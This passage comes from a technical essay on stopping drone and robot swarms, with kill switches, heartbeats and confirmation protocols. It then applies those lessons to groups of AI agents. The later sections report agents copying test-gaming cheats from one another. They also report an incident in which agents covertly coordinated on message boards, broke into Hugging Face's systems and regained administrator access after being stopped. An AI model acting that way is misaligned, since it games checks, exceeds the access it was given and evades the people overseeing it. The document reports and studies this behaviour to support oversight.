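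A robot's safe state is the condition it enters when stopped. A wheeled robot can usually cut its motors and stand still, but that isn't safe everywhere. In the real cloakroom trials, a stop order at a random moment would have left a robot in front of the fire exit more than a third of the time.

Drones have four main options, and each can do harm:

| Response | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
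| Hover | a charged battery, a position fix and moderate wind | lasts only minutes and fails in strong wind |
| Land straight down | enough control to descend | water, traffic or people below |
| Fly home | a clear path | collisions, if the whole swarm does it at once |
| Cut power | a working switch | the drone falls |

Accidents at drone light shows illustrate most of these dangers. The fleets were centrally scripted, so the accidents show what happens when many drones stop together, but not how a stop order spreads through a decentralized swarm.

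In July 2023, a pilot tried to make 500 show drones hover over a harbour in Melbourne. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the final report by Australia's transport safety investigator, found that the wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 metres per second soon after launch and later reached more than twice that. Drones drifted out of position and collided. About a minute and a half after the launch command, the pilot ordered the swarm to hold position but had not selected any drones, so the order was sent to none of them. A second order five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected. Most of them could not carry it out because their motors no longer produced enough lift in that wind, and they sank into the water. The operator lost 427 drones.

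About 1,000 drones were performing in a show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 when 89 of them came down. Six hit boardwalks and a bridge, according to *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove). The other 83 fell into the harbour, and nobody was hurt (DroneXL, 2026). *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) describes many drones suddenly flying out of formation and mentions radio interference as the suspected cause. No official findings confirm it. ATSB (2026) classed the accident as involving a data link and expected to complete its report in the last quarter of the year. Most of these drones were over water, so even a controlled landing straight down would not have saved them.

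Cutting power works even when a drone can no longer navigate. In Melbourne, the copilot cut power to a drone that was flying away. If one of the eight search drones from the earlier specification loses power at 40 metres, it falls for 2.9 seconds and hits the ground at 28 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. At a forward speed of 5 metres per second, it lands 14 metres further on. People therefore have to stay well clear of the flying area. The Melbourne operator's rules required a 70-metre empty zone around drones flying at 122 metres. The crew left 47 to 54 metres for a show that would reach 126 metres. The ATSB calculated that more than 100 metres would have been needed to contain a drone at that height with a tailwind of twice the limit.

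A crew may also decide that stopping is more dangerous than carrying on. In Orlando in December 2024, a crew launched a 500-drone show without sending the drones the file with their final flight paths. *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes how drones collided and fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The whole show was also rotated by 7°, which brought the boundary fence in the drones' software too close to the audience. A 7° rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres. After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue, partly because of the steps involved in pausing it and recovering the drones in the air, which shows that a complicated stop procedure may go unused in an emergency. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident, but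 that doesn't prove the decision was right.

Mejias and Roberts argue that in an emergency an autonomous aircraft has to find possible landing places, choose the lowest-risk one and still be able to reach it. Small swarm drones can rarely do this. The ones in Melbourne had no sensors for avoiding each other or for finding a clear landing place. The designer then has to choose one safe state in advance to suit the ground below. Landing would destroy all eight search drones over a lake, but they fly over a field. Landing also suits them because their separation rule ignores height, so no drone should be directly below another.

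### Getting the order to every robot

The simplest channel is a direct broadcast from the operator to every robot. Suppose each search drone misses 40% of messages, the rate that Phillips and colleagues measured, and that the losses are independent. The chance that k broadcasts reach all N drones at least once is (1 − 0.4ᵏ)ᴺ:

| Broadcasts | All 8 drones reached | All 1,000 drones reached |
|---|---|---|
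| 1 | 1.7% | practically never |
| 5 | 92% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 16 | more than 99.99% | 99.96% |

Each broadcast of the stop order reaches 60% of the drones that missed all the earlier ones, so a thousand drones need only six more broadcasts than eight drones do for a 99.9% chance that every drone receives it. At two broadcasts per second, the ten that eight drones need take about 5 seconds, which is within the 10 seconds that the specification allows for the order to arrive and the drones to react. In the meantime, the swarm is only partly stopped. After the first broadcast, on average, about five of the eight drones are braking or descending while the other three still fly among them.

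Repeating the stop order doesn't help if an attacker jams the channel or a hill blocks it, because every copy is lost. Robots can get the order around a hill by relaying it. Each robot that receives the order passes it on once, so it can reach others that the operator's radio cannot.

When all eight drones are within the operator's range, relaying the order has no advantage over repeating it. If the operator broadcasts once and every drone that receives the order rebroadcasts it once, the order reaches all eight with a probability of 99.4%, using up to nine transmissions. Nine broadcasts by the operator would reach all eight with a probability of 99.8%. Relaying is less reliable because a drone's own rebroadcast does not help it receive the order.

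Relaying a stop order also takes time in a spread-out swarm. Suppose the eight drones form a line in which each can reach only the next, and each repeats the order every half second until the next drone receives it. The order then takes an average of 6.7 seconds to reach the last drone, and more than 10 seconds about 2% of the time. Relaying also depends on robots whose software may be the reason for the stop.

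A separate radio avoids that dependency. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a kill switch that uses one, built at the US Army Research Laboratory for tests with up to eight drones. Each drone carries a small unit with its own radio, processor and battery. When the unit receives a stop order, it opens a relay that cuts power to the flight controller, so it works even if the controller's software has crashed. The operator has a box with one switch per drone and another that stops them all, for emergencies in which several drones fail or nobody can tell which one is at fault. The switch that stops them all also rules out the mistake in Melbourne, since the operator doesn't have to select any drones.

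On the bench, the team tested all eight units with indicator lights in place of the relays, and each unit responded within a fraction of a second. In the field they tested three units, one of them attached to a real drone that stayed on the ground with its rotors spinning. The drone's flight controller lost power in a fraction of a second, but the rotors turned for another 2.5 seconds because the circuits that drive the motors had their own power supply. The team then drove a unit attached to a light to the far end of the field, 664 metres away, and the order still worked. They did not test the system in flight, and they recommended doing so before anyone relied on it.

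The relay stays closed unless an order arrives. If the radio link fails, a light on the operator's box goes out and the drone flies on. Marshall and Everson chose this design so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a healthy drone. But a main purpose of the system is to stop drones that leave the test area, and it cannot stop one that has flown out of radio range.

### Stopping when the signal stops

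With a heartbeat, the operator's station keeps sending a permission signal, and any robot that has not received one for a set time (the timeout) stops by itself. The operator stops the swarm by turning the signal off. This works under jamming and in a partition, where repeated stop orders fail, because no message has to reach the robots.

The disadvantage is that lost signals cause false stops. If the station sends ten signals a second, a drone with a 1-second timeout stops when it misses ten in a row. The chance that such a run begins after any given signal is 0.6 × 0.4¹⁰. Over ten minutes the station sends 6,000 signals to each of the eight drones, which gives about three false stops. A longer timeout reduces them quickly, but a drone then flies further before it reacts:

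| Timeout | False stops in 10 minutes, 8 drones | Distance flown first at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 295 | 5 m |
| 1 s | 3 | 10 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.03 | 15 m |
| 2 s | 0.0003 | 20 m |

These figures are for drones that resume flying after each false stop. If the drones instead land and stay down, a 1-second timeout grounds an average of two or three of the eight within ten minutes.

With a 2-second timeout, a drone flies 20 metres before it starts to brake, and if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 metres to stop. If a busy road runs along the edge of the field, the drones would have to turn back 45 metres before they reach it.

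Losses that come in bursts make false stops more common than the table suggests. In the Army's field test, the light that showed contact with the distant unit went out several times, for up to a few seconds at a time, until the team adjusted the ground antenna. That light goes out only after 15 unanswered signals, or about 2.25 seconds. If the unit was missing the signals, not just failing to get its replies through, a 2-second timeout would have stopped a drone each time.

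A shared disturbance can stop many drones at once. With independent losses at the rates above, a thousand drones with a 2-second timeout would have about 0.04 false stops in ten minutes, so such losses could not plausibly account for the 89 drones in Sydney.

Several radio links in parallel can help. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop costs less than €90. A handheld sender transmits 20 signals a second over Bluetooth, 20 over ESP-NOW and about nine over the long-range LoRa link. If no signal arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts power to its motors. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it travels 45 centimetres in those 300 milliseconds.

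The team switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings and measured the delay:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

Fabian and colleagues measured these delays from the release of the stop until the power came back on. They timed the return of power instead of the cut because the voltage takes time to fall after a cut, and because the 300-millisecond timeout could have cut the power first. The measurements show how fast the radio links are, but not how quickly the motors lose power. The tests used only one robot, so they don't show what happens when many robots share the radio channel.

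At 40% loss, one link with 20 signals a second and a 300-millisecond timeout would cause a false stop about every 20 seconds. Adding a second such link with independent losses would reduce that to about one an hour. But Bluetooth and ESP-NOW both use the 2.4 GHz band, so interference can easily affect both. LoRa alone would be a poor backup at this loss rate, because two missed signals in a row would exceed the timeout.

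If the operator's radio can't reach the whole field, the robots can relay the heartbeat too. The designer then has to stop old signals from circulating, or the robots could keep renewing each other's permission after the operator has turned the signal off. One solution is to number the signals and have each robot accept a signal only if its number is higher than any it has already received. Even then, if the last signal passes through four relays and each takes 2.8 seconds, the longest broadcast delay that Phillips and colleagues measured, it could take 11.2 seconds to reach the last drone, whose timeout begins only then.

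### Forged orders and forged permission

Anyone who can imitate the operator's radio may be able to stop the swarm. In the Army system, each message is a single byte, and one value stops all the drones while another restores their power. A byte is too small to include proof of who sent it, so any protection has to come from the radio itself.

An operator usually proves that an order is genuine with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. The robots carry a matching public key, which lets them check signatures but not create them. If the operator and all the robots shared one secret key instead, an attacker who captured one robot could forge orders to all the others. Each order also needs a mission number and a serial number. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine stop order during Monday's test and replay it on Tuesday. If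 the robots relay orders to each other, each one should check the signature before passing an order on, so that the swarm doesn't spread forged orders.

Strict checks create the opposite risk, that a robot rejects a genuine order because its key is out of date or its copy of the message is damaged. Factory machines have emergency buttons that anyone can press, on the principle that an unnecessary stop is better than a missed one. Whether that principle suits a swarm depends on the safe state. Accepting a doubtful stop order does little harm if slow wheeled robots stand still in response, but a forged order could kill someone if it makes drones cut their power over a crowd.

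Signatures give a heartbeat swarm little protection against hostile stops, because an attacker can stop it by jamming the heartbeat. Signing the heartbeat matters more, since a forged heartbeat could keep the swarm flying after the operator has tried to stop it. An attacker could also do this with genuine signals. Suppose the attacker intercepts all the heartbeats for a minute, which is 600 signals, and passes on only one per second, enough to keep drones with a 2-second timeout flying. The attacker then has 540 valid signals left, which can keep the swarm flying for another nine minutes after the operator turns the heartbeat off. Serial numbers don't prevent this, because the signals still arrive in the right order. Each signal also needs a timestamp, and each drone a reasonably accurate clock, so that it can reject old signals.

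The secret key that signs stop orders should not be on any robot or computer that directs the mission. In the fleets that Zhou and Hunt propose, robots ignore a central node if they suspect an attacker has taken it over. If the key is on a separate device, the robots can reject the node's orders and still accept a signed order to stop.

A signature does not help if a robot receives a genuine order but does not act on it, either because of a bug or because an attacker controls the robot. The stop mechanism then has to work even if the rest of the robot does not respond, as the Army's separate unit does. Such a unit should not run the same program as the rest of the robot, because a single error could then disable both in every member of the swarm.

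### Confirming that every robot has stopped

After a stop order, the operator has to know whether people can safely walk onto the field. A search drone should therefore confirm that it is on the ground and that its rotors have stopped. Reporting its flight mode or that a relay has opened is not enough. In Melbourne, the control screen still showed most of the drones in hold mode when it lost contact with them, although they had been sinking. The Army unit confirms that it has opened its relay, but the rotors can go on turning for 2.5 seconds. To confirm that the rotors have stopped, the drone's radio needs power after the motors have lost theirs, which is another reason for a separate battery.

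Confirmations can also get lost. If a drone replies each time it receives the order, and each message has a 60% chance of arriving, a broadcast has a 36% chance of producing a confirmation from any given drone. After ten broadcasts, there's a 99.9% chance that all eight drones have received the order, but only a 91% chance that the operator has heard from all of them. It takes 21 broadcasts to raise the operator's chance to 99.9%.

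Many replies at once can overload the radio. Marshall and Everson found that their radios crashed when 21 messages of 19 bytes each arrived together, so they reduced each message to one byte. Even then, the confirmation lights sometimes lagged when all eight units replied together, though the units stopped without noticeable delay.

If the robots relay the order, they can also collect the confirmations. This is a case of termination detection, which means establishing that an activity spread over many machines has ended everywhere. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a standard method in 1980. Applied to a stop order, it works as follows:

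1. The operator's station sends the order to the robots it can reach and waits for a reply from each.
2. A robot that receives the order for the first time records the sender as its parent. It starts to stop and sends the order to its other neighbours.
3. If a robot receives another copy, it replies to that sender immediately.
4. A robot replies to its parent only when it has reached its safe state and has received a reply to every copy it sent.
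5. When the station has all its replies, every robot that received the order has stopped.

Suppose the station can reach only drone A, which can reach B and C, and C can also reach D. A sends the order to land to B and C, and C sends it to D. D lands and replies to C. B replies to A once it has landed, and C replies to A once it has landed and has D's reply. Once A has landed and has replies from B and C, it replies to the station. This single reply confirms that all four drones have landed, and the station doesn't need a list of them.

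The method assumes that every message arrives eventually, so robots have to resend lost ones. If D crashes before it replies, C waits forever and the station never gets its confirmation. The operator should treat a missing confirmation as "unknown" and keep people off the field. A Byzantine robot can cause a more dangerous error by replying without stopping. The confirmation remains valid only if stopped robots ignore everything except a restart order. Otherwise a drone could land, confirm, and take off again when it receives a delayed order to search another cell.

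Suppose a fifth drone, E, is behind a hill and out of radio range of the station and the other drones. None of them sends it the order, so none waits for its reply, and the station receives a complete confirmation while E is still flying. The method covers only the robots that the order reached. This problem, called unknown membership, is especially serious when robots can join or leave the swarm during a mission.

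The simplest remedy is to list every robot that took off and require a separate confirmation for each name. The names must be unique. In the Army system, someone sets each unit's number with small switches, and if two units had the same number, a reply from one would light the lamp for both. The list must also include drones that the swarm has classified as lost, since E may be among them.

A heartbeat lets the operator infer that the drones have landed without replies from them or a list of them. A search drone flying at 5 metres per second with a 2-second timeout starts to brake 2 seconds after its last signal, then takes 2.5 seconds to stop and up to 20 seconds to descend. Every drone that follows the rule is therefore on the ground within 24.5 seconds of its last signal, including drones that nobody knew about. If a drone's stop mechanism is broken, the operator can instead wait until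 its battery must be empty, which for the Melbourne drones would have been about 26 minutes after take-off.

### Starting again

A stopped swarm should restart only when the operator deliberately orders it, not just because the heartbeat returns. If it restarted automatically, a poor link would make the drones repeatedly stop and start, and a person who had walked up to a stopped drone could be hurt. Athena's handheld sender has a separate button to release the stop.

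The Army system has no command for restoring power to a single drone. Instead, the operator turns off that drone's stop switch and then uses a switch that restores power to all of them. This is risky because drones that should remain off get power for a moment, until their own stop switches cut it again. The danger is limited because the flight controllers start up disarmed, so the drones don't take off when the power returns, and because the system ignores the restart switch while the stop-all switch is on.

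When drones relay commands to each other, the commands can also arrive out of sequence. Suppose an operator stops the swarm, restarts it, then notices a problem and stops it again. A drone that receives the restart command last would take off while the others stay down. Serial numbers solve this, because each drone obeys the highest-numbered command it has received and ignores any lower-numbered one that arrives later.

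The search drones' specification would need a change as well. It requires every drone to reach its safe state within 30 seconds of a stop order and stay there, which forbids any later flight. A corrected version is

□(stop ⇒ ◇≤30 ((∀i: safe(i)) W restart)),

where p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

Before a restart, someone also has to check that the swarm still meets the assumptions behind its proofs and tests. Two drones may lie 2 metres apart on the ground without breaking the separation rule, but they break it as soon as one takes off. Some drones may have landed out of radio range of the rest, so the group starts out split. Batteries are emptier than at the first launch, and cells that the drones had claimed but not yet photographed may still be marked as taken.

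### Whether to restore a centre

Stopping would be simpler if the swarm had a leader to receive the order, pass it on and collect the confirmations. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, propose a swarm that chooses its own leader. The robots start out independent, but when they meet, they can agree that one will supervise the other. These links form a hierarchy with a single "brain" robot at the top. Sensor information travels up the hierarchy and instructions travel down, and each robot communicates only with its direct neighbours. The groups can also split, each with its own brain, and merge again.

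Zhu and colleagues argue that swarms without any hierarchy have stayed out of practical use because they are very hard to design, slow to reach decisions and hard to predict when conditions change. Central control is easier to design but has single points of failure. A hierarchy that the robots form and repair themselves is meant to combine the advantages of both.

The team tested the system with up to 12 real robots, a mix of drones and wheeled e-pucks, on tasks such as crossing an obstacle field, choosing between two openings and finding a missing robot. The real robots completed every mission. When the brain failed, another robot automatically took its place. In simulations with 65 robots, the swarm continued its mission even when each robot had a two-thirds chance of failing. After a 30-second loss of all communication, it re-formed and left behind at most three robots.

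Larger swarms failed to form the hierarchy more often. In simulation, every trial with up to 125 robots succeeded within the time limit. About 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots failed, as did about 20% of those with 220 to 250. The limit for 250 robots was 25 minutes, longer than the search drones' whole mission.

The main experiments did not include an order to stop the whole swarm, and the features that make the hierarchy robust could make it harder to stop. A replacement brain continues with the same mission goals, so disabling the brain doesn't end the mission. If the brain obeys a stop order and goes silent before passing it on, the other robots may replace it. An order to one brain stops only that brain's group, so if the swarm has split, the operator has to find every brain. A stop order lost near the top of the hierarchy leaves the most robots running. If a brain supervises eight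 robots directly in a swarm of 250, and the rest are divided evenly among those eight, an order that fails to reach one of the eight leaves about 31 robots running.

The case for full decentralization rests on the same weakness. A flat swarm has no robot whose failure or capture affects all the others at once. An attacker who takes over a brain can direct its whole group, whereas a hostile robot in a flat swarm can influence the others only through its neighbours, which can compare what it sends with what other robots report. Automatically replacing failed brains doesn't help if a captured brain seems to be working normally. Zhu and colleagues credit flat swarms with redundancy, scalability and some built-in fault tolerance, and they claim to preserve these properties. Their fault experiments support that claim for robots that break down, but they did not test robots that send false information.

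The dispute is mainly about who should coordinate the work, and a swarm can have a central stop without central coordination. With a heartbeat, the operator's station controls only whether the robots can continue, not where they go. The swarm is still not fully decentralized, because every robot stops if the station fails.

Adding a second station changes the balance between false stops and missed stops. Suppose each station has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the other. If a signal from either station is enough to keep the robots going, station failures end 0.01% of missions early, but an operator has to silence both stations to stop the swarm. If the robots need signals from both, silencing either station stops them, but station failures end about 2% of missions early. For drones over a crowd or a busy road, a missed stop is likely to be worse than an unnecessary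 one, provided the drones have somewhere safe to land.

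## What carries over to large groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of them at once. Whoever is responsible for such a group has the same problems as a robot swarm's operator: specifying the outcome, checking that the group is producing it, and stopping the group if it isn't.

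Large groups of AI agents have a lot in common with robot swarms. Each agent knows only its own task and what it can read of the others' work, and the group may do something that no agent was told to do. Agents also coordinate by stigmergy, meaning through changes to a shared environment, as when one saves a note in a folder that another opens later.

But a robot's local rule is a short program that somebody wrote and can read. An agent's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on all the text it is given. An agent can also make a plan, explain it to others and divide the work among them. Experiments and a serious incident in 2026 provide evidence for both views.

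### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were to report any task the agent couldn't complete and not to write code to suit particular tests. Honest agents either reported the problem or submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, while cheating agents made that test pass.

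Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds. Before submitting, an agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check had labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

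This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. A cheat could appear in the record only after a teammate had cheated, so the agents that saw one may also have had the more tempting problems. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this by planting the cheats:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna (used in most experiments) | 44% | 96% | 100% |
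| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but it varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Most of gpt-5.6-luna's high starting rate of cheating came from the wording of the team instructions rather than from the group. The instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

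Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. When another copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the permission explanation. But agents copied the cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so a teammate's example isn't needed for much of the effect.

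The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, without labels. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

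The planted cheat cannot account for most of that initial 11%, because only six of the 191 live agents in each network (about 3%) could have seen it. The others had seen only honest code that failed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The 2% figure must therefore include conditions in which hardly any agents cheated, probably including a second problem on which none of 3,055 did. A cheating neighbour clearly matters, but comparing 44% with 2% exaggerates its effect on a problem where agents are already inclined to cheat.

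### Contagion as a rate equation

The macroscopic models used for robots can describe this kind of spread too. Let x be the share of live agents that cheat in one round. Suppose an agent cheats with a probability of 8% if none of its neighbours cheated in the previous round, and 44% if at least one did. A quarter of the positions belong to planted honest agents, so each neighbour is a cheater with a probability of about 0.75x. If the cheaters are evenly spread, the share in the next round is

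0.08 + 0.36 × (1 − (1 − 0.75x)⁶).

Starting from 11%, the equation gives 23%, 32% and 37% over the next three rounds and settles near 40%. Vaid measured 30% overall after three rounds, with 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. The two probabilities are rough estimates, so the approximate match is weak evidence for the model. The errors do follow a familiar pattern, with the equation overestimating more in clustered networks. Random links come closer to the good mixing that the equation assumes, while in a clustered network a cheater mostly reaches agents that have already seen a cheat. Vaid cautions that the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the two kinds of network.

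According to the equation, while cheaters are rare, each one causes about 6 × 0.75 × 0.36 = 1.6 additional cheaters in the next round. Cheating spreads by itself when this number is above 1, as it is here, and stays at the background level when it is below 1.

Warnings from honest agents can push the number of new cheaters each cheater causes below 1. In another experiment, agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning from an honest agent, 61 of 80 cheated. With one warning, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. If agents in the network responded in the same way, each cheater would cause 3.4 new ones without a warning, 0.7 with one and 0.1 with two. In the real networks, warnings held the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

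Warnings also work better before a cheat has been accepted. Among warned agents, 82% cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it had no label. Operators therefore need to give warnings before the automatic check approves the work.

A rate equation suits AI agents because it requires only counts and rates, not the agent's program. The rates, however, apply only under narrow conditions. Engineers can calculate some of a robot's rates from geometry, but nobody can calculate how often an agent will copy a cheat. That rate has to be measured, and measurements from one problem or model may be useless for the next.

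The model also needs to include some of the agents' history. In one experiment, agents solved one problem and then a new one that started with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent may remove much of the carry-over, if the shared record also starts empty.

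### The July 2026 incident

Vaid controlled what each agent could read. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other. OpenAI describes this in a technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning on OpenAI's premises and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

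OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some began leaving messages in a storage service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% were among these 198. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

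| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents that use the storage service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity has made the service unavailable, responders take it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents set up a new message board the next day. |
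| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end at about the same time, and activity falls. |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model use material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. A new alert leads responders to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | Responders disable 311 repositories that agents used for messages, remove 22 administrator accounts and block the test. |
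| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the main model's family have shut down. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Staff find one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family, and shut it down. |

One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May, and the responders in June correctly identified what the agents were doing. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages even after the outage in July. The alerts measured symptoms in individual components, such as network scans and service failures. Nobody had set a limit on messages between agents that were not supposed to communicate, although counting those messages would have been a simple group-level measure.

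Recognising a group pattern afterwards was also slow. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. Unlike robot operators, who usually have too few reports, they had more material than they could read and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data.

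Activity dropped on 12 July, when many runs ended together. METR doesn't know why they ended, so the drop does not show that anyone had stopped the group. The runs that ended included all the central coordinators of the attack that METR had identified, and losing them may have disrupted the rest. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scoring, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors reduced activity.

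The events of 19 July show why stopping the agents was not enough. The material they had left in storage was still there a week later, and agents based on another model could use it. Taking the storage service offline on 5 July had not been enough either, because agents set up a new message board within a day of the restart.

On 19 July, agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems during the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If the teams on call for a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They now stop the activity when they are unsure, just as a robot stops when it loses its heartbeat signal. Half an hour is still a long time for a group of this size, since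 agents posted an average of roughly 280 messages and files every half hour in July.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

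It is less certain how much the agents influenced each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the board quickly joined the attack. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were an unusual minority. Vaid's planted cheats are better evidence that exposure itself changes behaviour.

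Another case resembles Vaid's experiments more closely. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents that looked there for good techniques also found fraudulent ones. According to Vaid, some agents reported the cheating to the group but could not stop it.

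### Which results survive

Whether a result about robots applies to AI agents depends on the assumptions behind it. Six assumptions matter most:

| Assumption about robots | Results that depend on it | What an operator can still use without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are known and fixed | model checking of the group, rates calculated from the program | specifications, tests, measured rates |
| Communication is limited | predictions based on neighbours, snapshots over known links | checks on recorded messages |
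| Members are identical | cutoffs, fault detection by comparison with the majority | counts with a separate state for each type |
| Membership is fixed | averages, limits on the ratio of faulty members | a heartbeat |
| Speed is limited | reachable sets, braking distances | imposed limits on actions |
| Members don't reason about the monitor | self-tests, monitoring based on members' reports | records and references outside the members' control |

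**Known and fixed rules.** A model checker needs a complete list of what each member could do next, and nobody can write one for a language model. The models in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, yet adding one sentence changed how often they cheated. People can still prove things about the software around the agents. They might prove, for example, that a storage service accepts only permitted requests, whatever an agent is trying to achieve. But agents could still use a permitted request for another purpose. The first message board at OpenAI required no software flaw, because agents used access the company had given them.

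Testing still works, but the number of runs can be misleading. Vaid's second problem produced 3,055 submissions without a cheat. If these were independent, the formula for failure-free runs would support a cheating rate below 1 in 1,000. But on Vaid's first problem, 30% of agents in networks without warnings cheated by the last round. A tester learns more from a wide range of tasks, instructions and models than from repeating one task thousands of times.

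**Limited communication.** Only robots within radio range can influence an alpha robot, but a message in shared storage can reach every agent with access, including ones that start days later. More than 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours of the first post. Models based on neighbours are therefore unreliable unless the operator enforces the network's structure, as Vaid did. Chandy and Lamport's snapshots have a similar problem, because they include only messages on known channels. METR found that the agents also used other, smaller message boards, which a snapshot of the main one would miss.

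Wide access does help with resilient averaging, because agents that can all read each other's values form the dense network it needs.

**Identical members.** Agents that run the same model have identical weights, so they begin more alike than any two robots, but they can take on very different roles. One agent in the July incident organised much of the work and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The group was decentralized in the sense that no one had appointed a leader, but it was closer to the self-organised hierarchy of Zhu and colleagues than to a flat swarm. A counting model can give coordinators their own state, but a cutoff proof that treats members as interchangeable does not apply unless it includes every role that agents may invent.

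Agents with identical weights are also more likely to make the same errors. Vaid's reviewer was an exception, since it rejected nearly all the cheats even though it ran the same model as the agents that copied them. A model can apparently detect a violation that it would commit itself, at least when it is assigned to look for one and the rule is explicit. A different model is still a safer reviewer, because the result covers only one kind of cheating.

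**Fixed membership.** New batches of agents joined the board on 10 and 11 July while others finished their runs, so an average or fault ratio calculated for the original group would soon have been out of date. In principle, a company can list its agents more reliably than a drone operator can track aircraft, because each agent has to start on a computer. But such a list can still be incomplete, as the checkpoint OpenAI found on 29 July shows.

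**Limited speed.** The drones of Phillips and colleagues had limited speed, so they could calculate every position they might reach in the next 4 seconds. An agent has no comparable limit, because it can use one exposed password to enter another company's system in a single step. In July, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

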